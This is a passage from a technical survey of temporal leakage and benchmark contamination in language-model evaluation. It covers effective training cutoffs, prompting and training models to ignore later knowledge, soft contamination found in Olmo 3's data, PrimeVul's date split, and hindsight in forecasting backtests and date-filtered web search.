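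The models trained only on the Pile, an open collection of text, matched their reported date much better. The Pile's creators had included the March 2020 version of Wikipedia three times, and perplexity was lowest on that month's version. Cheng and colleagues found an earlier effective cutoff for a model trained on a deduplicated Pile.

FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's site, but the model still matched article versions from around January 2020 because other sites had copied the text. Excluding a website therefore doesn't keep its content out of the training data.

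A model with an early effective cutoff may still have trained on later test items. RedPajama best matches Wikipedia from 2019, but its training data includes the 2023 copy, so an article from 2021 is not an unseen test item. The method also requires the probability a model assigns to each token, which many commercial services don't provide. It remains useful for open models, and *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies it to five more.

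### Later test items, buffers and date-limited models

The most reliable remedy is to use only test items from after the base model's release. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model's weights can't contain anything from after that date if they stay fixed. This is certain for a downloaded model, but Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date less reliable for models available only through a company's servers. A reliable release date can replace $t_b$, the uncertain end of the base model's training data, in the rule that test items must be later than $\max(t_f, t_b)$. The drawback is that a newly released model has no such test items at first, and a benchmark may need months to collect enough for a precise score.

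Paleka and colleagues also suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, which gives evaluators more test items. They note that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, so a buffer may soon save little time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a three-month buffer would have ended on 16 May 2026, when the fitted curve was still above its low level. Waiting until June would have been enough by that estimate, but the release was then only five weeks away. A buffer is also unsafe if the stated date covers only pre-training. Nemotron 3 Ultra has eight months of newer post-training data, which most buffers would not cover.

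A third option is to pre-train a model only on text from before the test period. Even old events can then serve as test items. Li and colleagues mention one example, DatedGPT, and Thomas and colleagues' yearly models show that this is feasible at a small scale. But Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *TEMPO* that this approach requires a separate model for each cutoff date. The cost limits most researchers to small models, so the results may not carry over to the larger models that people use.

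The text itself also has to predate the boundary. An archive copy made before the boundary can't include later writing, but a newer copy of a page with an old publication date might, because publishers often update pages without changing the date.

### Telling a model to ignore what it learned later

Prompting a current model to answer as if the date were earlier would take far fewer resources. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this on models from 2024 in *ExAnte*. Their question-answering task asks for the exact dates of unpredictable events. They first checked that the model had learned the date, because it can't leak a date it hasn't learned. They then set a cutoff a week, a month or a year before the event and counted how often the model still gave the right date.

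When told only to assume that it was an earlier date, GPT-4o leaked the answer 67% of the time with a one-week gap and 12% with a one-year gap. An explicit instruction not to use later information reduced these rates to 38% and 3.5%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same instruction left the one-week rate at about 98%. Asking a model to check its own answer usually worked best, but no prompt worked consistently across the tasks. When asked to list notable research papers from before a date, the models named later papers in at least 38% of cases under every prompt.

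A low leakage rate can also come with less useful answers. When GPT-4o predicted share prices, the explicit instruction reduced its leakage from 87% to 7%. But the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491, so many of its answers were probably not serious forecasts.

Newer models still leak. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, used an adapted version of the same question-answering task:

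| Model | Leakage, cutoff 1 day before the event | 14 days before | 30 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.0% | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 41.8% | 40.5% |

The wording and position of the instruction also matter. "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and putting the instruction before the question worked better than putting it after. Evaluators who use such prompts should therefore measure leakage with their own wording. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), which tests another prompting method, includes only questions that every model answers correctly without a cutoff instruction in two of its question sets. This helps evaluators avoid mistaking a lack of knowledge for compliance with the instruction.

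Training reduces leakage further. Ding and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to judge whether an answer used information from after the cutoff. Average leakage on the questions fell from 77% to under 1% for one model and from 70% to 6% for the other. But when the models wrote facts about a Wikipedia topic, 14% and 12% of the results still contained leakage. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on other tasks.

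Zhang and Stadie used reinforcement learning on three tasks: ranking shares, estimating athletes' salaries and predicting court decisions. The model must list its evidence with dates, and a checker counts the claims from after the cutoff. For each question, the model makes several attempts. If any of them contains a leaked claim, each attempt with $n$ leaked claims receives the reward

$$e^{-0.5n},$$

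so a clean attempt earns 1 and an attempt with one leak earns about 0.61. Only when all the attempts are clean does the reward depend on the quality of the prediction. This reduced the share of leaked claims from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

The checker examines only the evidence the model writes down. If a model has memorised which shares rose, it could still cite older facts that support the right ranking, and the checker would find no leak. Zhang and Stadie compare the results with a control set of events from after February 2026, whose outcomes the models couldn't have learned. On the share-ranking task, one trained model scored 0.625, while its untrained version scored 0.476 on the control set. They take this as evidence of genuine prediction from older information. But the main test covers the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the control covers a different period, so easier questions or remaining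 memorisation could also explain the gap. Until someone separates these explanations, relying on an instructed or retrained model is a weaker way to test prediction than using items from after the model's release.

### When a temporal benchmark expires

A temporal OOD benchmark has fixed test years, but new base models are trained on increasingly recent data. Once that data covers the test years, the test items can no longer be assumed unseen, even if every team fine-tunes only on data from before the benchmark's split date. Wild-Time was released in 2022, so a base model pre-trained on web text from 2025 may have been trained on the papers whose subject categories it has to predict. That text may also include the answers, since many web listings show a paper's title and category together. Similarly, the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra may already include the screens from after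 September 2025 that were added to AssayBench.

Whether a benchmark has expired depends on the base model as well as the benchmark's age. The test is still valid for a model released before the test years, though the score may be of little use for judging current models. Comparing model generations is riskier, because a newer base model that scores higher on the same test years may generalise better or may have been trained on more text about those years. A fair comparison needs test items from after the newer model's release.

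An expired benchmark can still show how well fine-tuning on older labels works on later items, but the base model's training data may already cover the later period. If the water company used a base model pre-trained after the app launch, that data might include text about the app and its common faults. The company's split would then understate how much the launch would have reduced the performance of a model trained without such text.

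Tools for measuring cutoffs also go out of date. The October 2025 version of LLMLagBench can't locate the end of training data that runs into 2026, because it has no questions from that year. FinCutBench adds new questions every month for this reason. Developers of other temporal benchmarks can do the same and publish a date for every item, so that users can drop items dated before their base model's release.

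## Finding copies and close relatives that cross the date

An item dated after the boundary can contain older content, as the water company's September copy of the March complaint does. Exact copies are easy to find, but looser relatives are harder to find and the case for removing them is less clear.

### Exact copies and small edits

Hashing finds exact copies with the least computation. A hash function turns a text into a short value, and identical texts always get the same value, so a program can list the matches after one pass through the data. But a single extra space changes the value. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, examined DiverseVul, a dataset of program functions for training detectors of security flaws. Its creators had removed duplicates by hash, yet 3.3% of the vulnerable functions in the test set still had a copy in the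 training set that differed at most in spacing. In two similar datasets, BigVul and CVEfixes, the shares were 12.7% and 18.9%.

The remedy is to normalise the text before hashing it, which means stripping out whatever doesn't matter. For code, Ding and colleagues strip spaces, tabs and line breaks. For customers' messages, it would make sense to ignore capitals and punctuation too. A developer who removes duplicates before splitting the data should keep the earliest copy, because keeping a later one would give old content a new date.

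Hashing misses any edit that survives normalisation. Edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, catches small ones. If the customer had changed "my bill" to "the bill", the distance would be 3 in a message of 45 characters. The drawback is cost, since 100,000 training messages and 10,000 test messages make a billion pairs. Large projects usually look for shared runs of words, called n-grams, instead. One measure is the Jaccard similarity of two texts' sets of n-grams, $A$ and $B$:

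$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A common rule flags any run of 13 shared words. It could never flag the March complaint, which has only nine.

A small edit can also change the correct answer. Ding and colleagues' PrimeVul dataset includes pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, which share at least 80% of their text but have opposite labels. A filter that deleted every near-duplicate would delete the hardest part of this test, so developers should check what changed before they remove anything.

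Whether to keep true copies depends on the purpose of the split. If it is meant to prevent contamination, the test set should contain no copies of training items. But customers repeat themselves, so a test without copies would be harder than real use. The company could report its score with and without them.

### Reworded items

"You have charged me for 180 units more than my meter shows" repeats the March complaint in different words, so a search for shared wording would find almost no overlap. Items can also leak with parts missing, with substitute answers or with added context. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) call these changes masking, noising and augmenting in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. Searches for long matching strings miss many of these altered copies.

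In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such items in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. For example, one test task is to write a Python function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the training data contains the same function in another programming language. They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination.

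They first used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

They embedded a 1% sample of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 GB of text. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they took 100 of the most similar texts from each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the problem, and a stronger model checked the pairs Gemini flagged.

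Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, which is not very surprising because the exercises are simple enough for beginners. Among the CodeForces problems, which come from programming contests, 75.9% had one. Standard filters, including those from several companies' published reports, removed few of the duplicate pairs. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems described different tasks that the same algorithm solves.

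Embedding searches also miss duplicates. The closest training text was a semantic duplicate for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, so a search that stopped at the nearest match would have missed most of the affected problems. Even among pairs with similarity above 0.8, 15–40% were not duplicates, so the judge was necessary. On pairs the researchers labelled by hand, the judge missed 30% of the cases where a CodeForces problem was a special case of the training problem, and it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

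### Why scores also rose on unseen items

Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how training on duplicates affects scores. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items from both halves. In MuSR, the model reads a murder mystery and picks the murderer from two suspects. The researchers made semantic duplicates of these mysteries by writing new stories from the same facts.

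| Benchmark and training items | Before | Seen items | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, new stories from the same facts | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, reworded tasks and new solutions | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, scores rose as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones, so memory of particular mysteries can explain little of the gain. From the training mysteries, the model learned to compare each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, which every mystery in the benchmark requires. The training answers also contained reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger solver. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning, scores rose to about 82% instead of 86–87%. MBPP's exercises have less in common, which may be why training on exact copies helped mainly with the exercises the model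 had seen.

Reworded items don't always raise scores. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, paraphrases barely changed the scores, and puzzles altered in three ways at once lowered them by more than 8 points. This result is hard to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half the benchmark. The developers have since fixed that error.

A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were semantic duplicates of a given MBPP problem, which gives a rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000. Spiesberger and colleagues applied this rate to MuSR by replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the scores were:

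| Base model | Items | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The Olmo result is the weakest, because there was no gain after five passes and part of the later gap came from a fall in the score of the model trained without duplicates. It is also debatable whether the amount of duplication was realistic. The rate for each mystery is realistic for simple coding exercises, but Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR, and duplicating 125 mysteries at once made murder mysteries 5% of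 the training set.

Soft contamination can therefore raise scores even on a test set written entirely after the split date. If someone used MuSR's generator to write 125 new mysteries tomorrow, those mysteries would be in the same position as the unseen half. A contaminated model would probably gain about 10 points on them, and no search for copies would find anything. The score would be a fair estimate of how well the model solves mysteries of this type, but it would overstate how well the model reasons about unfamiliar problems. White and colleagues call this sort of practice fair game, and ordinary fine-tuning does it on purpose. Palavalli and colleagues similarly found that further training GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, on ordinary items from the same dataset often helped as much as training it on the test items themselves.

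Spiesberger and colleagues recommend testing the model on a second benchmark from the same field. If only the score on the first benchmark rises, the model has probably learned that benchmark's type of question and not a broader skill. Scores stayed flat on their control for MuSR, another set of detective puzzles, but Olmo 3 scored only 28% there, close to the 24% expected from guessing. The score on the control for MBPP rose from 55% to 67% after training on semantic duplicates, so in that case the gain extended beyond MBPP.

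### The same people, projects and sources

Two items can also be related because they concern the same person or thing. If a customer complained about one leaking valve all spring, the model may learn to link that customer's address with leaks and sort the autumn messages correctly because of the address rather than the content. Developers usually check for this by grouping items by customer, patient, product family or software repository. In a random split, they can then put each whole group on one side, but in a time split, many groups have items from both before and after the date, and keeping those groups whole would mean discarding data. It is often better to report separate scores for customers with and without earlier messages, since the company will go on serving both.

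PrimeVul groups functions by commit, a set of code changes saved together, and keeps each group on one side of the split. In older datasets, random splits scattered functions from one commit across the training and test sets, even when the commit repaired the same flaw the same way in several places. But PrimeVul's training set can still contain a project's older flaws while its test set contains newer ones, which may resemble them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulInstruct*, describe how the image software ImageMagick repeatedly failed to check length fields. They also cite a finding by Google's Project Zero that at least half of 18 previously unknown flaws disclosed in 2022 were variants of ones that developers had already patched. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, use a stricter split for one of their tests,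 keeping each project entirely on one side.

Grouping by project misses relations between projects. Zhu and colleagues extracted a rule from a 2013 flaw in which a program failed to check that a certificate matched the server's name, and used the rule to find a 2021 flaw in a different program with the same omission. A split by project would treat the two flaws as unrelated. It probably should, because a detector is meant to apply lessons from old flaws to new code.

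New items can also come from old sources. If a clerk writes test messages in October by adapting spring complaints, the messages will be correctly dated but contain old material. To find such items, developers need a record of each item's sources and their dates. Without one, they can search for similar older texts, but they will miss any source they don't have. Rewriting old test items also carries over old material. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mathematics problem with changed details still relies on the same reasoning.

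### Which kinds of contamination a date split stops

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by the precautions that fail to stop it. Their five types show how much a date split covers, provided that its boundary is later than all of the model's training data:

| Type | What reaches the model | Does a date split stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item in any form, including a paraphrase | Yes, if no version was public before the boundary |
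| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the item | No, if the material is older |
| Temporal | The outcome that the item asks about | Yes, if the outcome became known after the boundary |
| Distributional | The pattern that many such items share | No |
| Acquired | The answer, which the model finds during the test | No |

Angulo and colleagues say time splits provide evidence but not proof, because reformatting alone can create or remove a difference between scores on older and newer items.

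They distinguish direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. MathArena is a hard case. It tests models on mathematics contests as soon as they take place and relies on the organisers to check that the problems are original. Yet its appendix lists problems from AIME 2025, an American school contest, that resemble older questions on Quora and Math StackExchange.

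Keeping the contest secret would not have removed the older questions from the web, so by the rule this isn't direct contamination. It is derivative contamination if the problem's setter adapted a web question, but not if they thought of the problem independently, because then the older question was not a source. Distributional contamination doesn't fit well either, because it concerns a general pattern, and the older question may reveal the method for one problem. The type therefore depends on how the setter came up with the problem, which an evaluator rarely knows, but the effect on the score is the same either way.

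Many of the CodeForces pairs raise the same difficulty. Angulo and colleagues cite soft contamination as an example of the distributional type, but Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate by its relation to a single test item. Angulo and colleagues say they have not yet tested their boundary rules. An evaluator can avoid choosing a type by recording instead whether an older text reveals the answer. If one does, a date split offers no protection, and only a search for similar texts can help.

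### PrimeVul

PrimeVul, from 2024, was an early attempt to combine dates with the removal of duplicates. Ding and colleagues merged four datasets, normalised and hashed the functions, and kept one copy of each. They then sorted the functions by commit date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. The result had 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones. They fine-tuned five models on BigVul or PrimeVul and compared the F1 scores:

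| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |

The labels, the duplicates and the dates all changed together, so this fall can't be attributed to time alone. BigVul labels every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, and manual checks found that only 25% of those labels were correct, compared with 86% and 92% for PrimeVul's two labelling methods. BigVul's test set also contained copies of training items. PrimeVul has a smaller share of vulnerable functions, which tends to lower F1 even if a detector's error rates stay the same. Switching the training data from BigVul to PrimeVul raised StarCoder2's score from 3.1 to 18.1 on the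 same test items, so part of its fall from 68.3 to 3.1 came from the training data. Isolating the effect of dates would require a random split of PrimeVul with the same labels and duplicate removal, but Ding and colleagues report none.

Ding and colleagues claim only that splitting PrimeVul by date reduces the risk of leakage. Their hashing would miss a copy with one renamed variable, and the split can't keep the test functions out of a newer base model's training data. Later work sometimes overstates the protection, as when *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a new detector, describes PrimeVul's chronological splits as preventing leakage.

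That training data probably includes many of the test functions by now, but current models still do badly on the pairs. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one, which random guessing would do about 25% of the time. GPT-4 scored 12.9% in 2024. In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk reported 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 8% for GPT-5.2 and 18% for Grok 4.3 on 200 of the pairs, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

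These models scored below chance because they tended to give both versions the same answer. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six sets of pairs, largely because it flagged so many functions. A model that flags every function gets an F1 of 0.67 on such pairs, even though it never tells the two versions apart.

The scores are also weak evidence of how well the models find flaws in whole programs, because the test gives them one function at a time and many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them. Systems that give the model more help do somewhat better. *CLEAR* (2026), which has a model reason about the code in several steps, reached 27.5% with the small model GPT-5 mini. VulInstruct, which supplies lessons from past flaws, reached 17.2%.

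## Checking for hindsight in questions, features, labels and search

A test can leak later information even when every item is correctly dated and has no copy in the training data. Whoever builds a test from past events already knows how they turned out. Knowledge of the outcomes can enter through the choice of questions, the recorded values and labels, or the web pages a model may search. The risk is greatest in a backtest, where a system must predict past events as if from an earlier date.

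### Questions chosen because they have answers

A backtest can use only questions whose answers are already known, and this restriction can reveal the answer. For example, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a backtest run in 2025 could include this question only if the answer was no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. A forecaster who knows the year of the test can infer the answer without knowing anything about her health.

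If a question has resolved long before its deadline, the answer is usually yes, so knowing that it has resolved leaks the answer. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can have an answer today only if that answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a 2025 dataset by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any model exploited this. The remedy is to select questions by their deadline and keep only those for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

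Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked such a specific question in advance, so the answer is almost certainly yes.

To measure such hints, Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small text model from 2021, on the earlier questions and tested it on the later ones without search. It scored over 80% on the yes/no questions, against 50% for guessing. On the four-option questions it scored up to 80%, against 25% for guessing, and it still scored 55% after they regenerated the questions with a newer model and better prompts. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%. The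 time split didn't remove the hints, because they came from how the questions were written, which was the same before and after the split date.

An answer can also become public before its recorded date. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for backtesting language models, lets models search up to the day before each question's recorded resolution date. One question was about a race in Monaco, and a report of the race was already online on the last permitted day.

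### Values and labels that changed later

In November 2001, the energy company Enron restated its earnings for several past years, and the new figures were much lower. Suppose someone backtests a model in 2026 by having it predict Enron's share price as of 2000. If the database holds only the restated earnings, the model may appear to have detected the fraud. S&P Capital IQ's *Point in Time vs Lagged Fundamentals* (2015) notes that many databases no longer contain the original figures. Point-in-time databases keep them, along with the date on which each figure became known.

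Some researchers use the latest figures but delay them by a few months to imitate the wait for a company's report. This corrects the timing, but the figures may still include later revisions. S&P Capital IQ, which sells point-in-time data, found that backtests using that data gave significantly different results from backtests using delayed figures.

Labels can change too. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues measured the effect in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), using 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal over two and a half years. They retrained a detector every week and tested it on the following week's programs. With the training labels available at the time, it caught 72% of malware while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless programs. With labels collected months later for the same training programs, it appeared to catch 91%. In both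 cases, every training program predated the test programs, so checking the programs' dates would not have revealed the problem.

Late labels are still the right ones for scoring the test. *EMBER2024* (2025), a malware benchmark, queried VirusTotal again at least 90 days after each file's first submission and labelled the file from the newest verdicts. But training on such labels and testing on the next week's files gives the detector about three months of hindsight. Developers can avoid this by training on the original verdicts or by leaving a gap between the training and test periods as long as the wait for labels.

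Security flaws in software can go undiscovered for years. Until a flaw is found, a dataset can't list the code as vulnerable, and the repaired version doesn't exist. Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025), in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog*, rebuilt four datasets year by year, using only the labels known at the time. They trained five detectors on each year's version and tested them on the next year's data and labels. They expected scores to rise as data accumulated and labels settled, but found no consistent improvement. They concluded that most of the models were not learning, which goes a little far, since some years' flaws may have been harder to detect than others'.

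### Drug descriptions that contain the outcome

Features can carry hindsight even when nobody has revised them. Morita, Mizuno and Kusuhara (2022) found this in *Investigation of a Data Split Strategy Involving the Time Axis* when comparing time and random splits for predicting drugs' side effects. They sorted 451 drugs by the date each went on sale and split them at October 1998, giving 361 training drugs and 90 test drugs. They also made 20 random splits of the same sizes. They predicted eight groups of side effects using six learning methods and nine sets of features, covering properties such as chemical structure, effects on gene activity and interactions with proteins.

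The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random drug with the side effect above a random drug without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Random splits scored higher than the time split for six of the eight groups, all except metabolic and nutritional disorders and disorders of the blood and lymphatic system. The gap was largest for liver and bile disorders, with a median of 0.072. Moving the boundary to January 1993 gave the same pattern, as did using random splits with the same share of affected drugs as the time split. The size of the gaps is less certain, because every run at a given boundary used the same test drugs.

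By several measures, the newer drugs were chemically similar to the older ones overall. Morita and colleagues suggest that the difficulty came from new families of drugs. For example, rapamycin and temsirolimus have similar, distinctive structures. Both were in the test set, and the models failed on them. A random split would often have put one of them in the training set.

For liver disorders, the pattern reversed when the features came from SemMed, and all six methods scored *higher* under the time split. SemMed is a database of relationships extracted from the titles and abstracts of medical articles, and the features were each drug's known interactions with proteins. The researchers had downloaded the database in December 2021, 23 years after the boundary. The five proteins that contributed most to the predictions all had known links to liver injury. Morita and colleagues suspect that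 scientists studied some of these interactions because the drug had already harmed patients' livers. If so, the features partly record the outcome they are supposed to predict.

They checked this by measuring how long after each test drug's approval the first article on each interaction appeared. Articles about the most useful proteins tended to appear sooner than the others. This fits their suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because they didn't know when the side effects were discovered, and regulators' guidelines also lead scientists to study certain proteins. Either way, nobody could have used an article published after a drug's launch to predict its side effects before the launch. Without the protein data and another set of features that might leak, Morita and colleagues' best AUC for liver disorders under the time split was about 0.68.

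### Searching the web as of an earlier date

Many backtests let a model search the web but restrict the results to pages dated before the forecast. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They collected roughly 100 pages per question from each engine and used a language model to score each page for later information. At least one page contained major later evidence for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. A model that reads only a few pages would find fewer leaks.

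Their examples show several ways in which later facts get past a date filter:

- **Edited pages.** A page on North Korean missile launches dated from 2017, but its owners had kept updating it through 2023.
- **Sidebars.** A 2016 article contained nothing newer in its main text, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
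- **Telling omissions.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which strongly suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Leaks were more common for older forecast dates, probably because pages had more time to change. On Google, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

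The ranking of search results can leak information about later events even if every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. The top result had the wrong date, but the second was an article about how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with the date except in light of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. A search for "June 18" showed little such bias. Paleka and colleagues can't prove that later events caused these rankings, but a search engine uses its current algorithm to rank old pages. Ranking a fixed archive by simple word counts would remove this leak, which checking the pages' text can't do, but the results would probably be less useful.

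El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leaked pages changed forecasts, using the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

$$(p-y)^2,$$

so lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. They used 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page gave away the answer. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. Because they chose questions with known leaks, this shows how much damage a leak can do, not the average effect on a backtest.

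A second language model can check search results before the forecaster reads them. Ma and colleagues tested this on 300 questions with four models. Their checker saw each result and the forecast date but not the question or its answer, so it couldn't favour evidence for either side. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Model | No search | Date filter and checker | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
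| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |

All four models scored 12.7 to 16.4 points higher with the date filter alone than with both the filter and the checker. That is more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in their main benchmark. The checker removed nearly 60% of the results, including legitimate ones such as schedules of future events, so not all of the difference is leakage. Paleka and colleagues also warn that an article removed by such filters because it was updated may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. The forecaster then gets neither version, although the original would have misled it at the time.

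In a separate audit of 10,000 results that had passed the checker, 137, or 1.37%, still contained later facts. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. If such leaks are spread at random, a model that reads ten results would see at least one leak about 13% of the time. Checkers can also flag pages that contain no leak. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one that flagged a page about typical June weather because the forecast date was in March.

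### Weighing each leaked claim

A leaked fact matters only if it affects the prediction. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, therefore split a model's written reasoning into single claims and search for the date when each became public. They weight each claim by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction's score when that claim is added, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. If $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of claim $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise, the leakage rate is

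$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

For example, if three claims have Shapley values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the second is leaked, the rate is 30%.

They tested three models on 1,942 questions that had resolved before all three models' knowledge cutoffs and 827 that resolved after them. The models couldn't have learned the outcomes of the later questions in training, so nearly all leakage on those questions had to come from search.

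| Questions | Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | Told the date, no search | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Before the cutoff | Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Before the cutoff | Search with claim checking | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| After the cutoff | Told the date, no search | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After the cutoff | Date-filtered search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
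| After the cutoff | Search with claim checking | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

On the earlier questions, date-filtered search multiplied leakage by 2.5 to 4.7. Claim checking removed most of it, but the checking system uses much the same procedure as the leakage measure, so the low rates partly reflect that overlap. The measure also covers only a model's written output, and a memorised outcome can affect the answer without appearing there.

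Claim checking lowered performance more on some tasks than on others. When Qwen3.5-35B used date-filtered search to rank shares over the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, 73% of its weighted reasoning relied on leaked information. Claim checking cut this to 12% and lowered the performance score from 0.724 to 0.613. For US Supreme Court cases, it cut leakage from 33% to 6%, but the score fell only from 0.835 to 0.818. Lawyers' arguments and earlier rulings were probably enough to predict most of those decisions.

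### Adjusting a backtest score

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, August 2026) directly estimates how much leakage improves the scores of models without search, which a leakage rate doesn't show. It defines inflation, $B$, as the average amount by which leaked outcomes lower a model's Brier score on questions from before its cutoff. The adjusted score is the measured score plus $B$.

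Small leaks can cause much of this inflation. Suppose that, without leakage, a model gives a 40% probability to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement. In general, a leak that moves the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the truth reduces the Brier score by a fraction $w(2-w)$.

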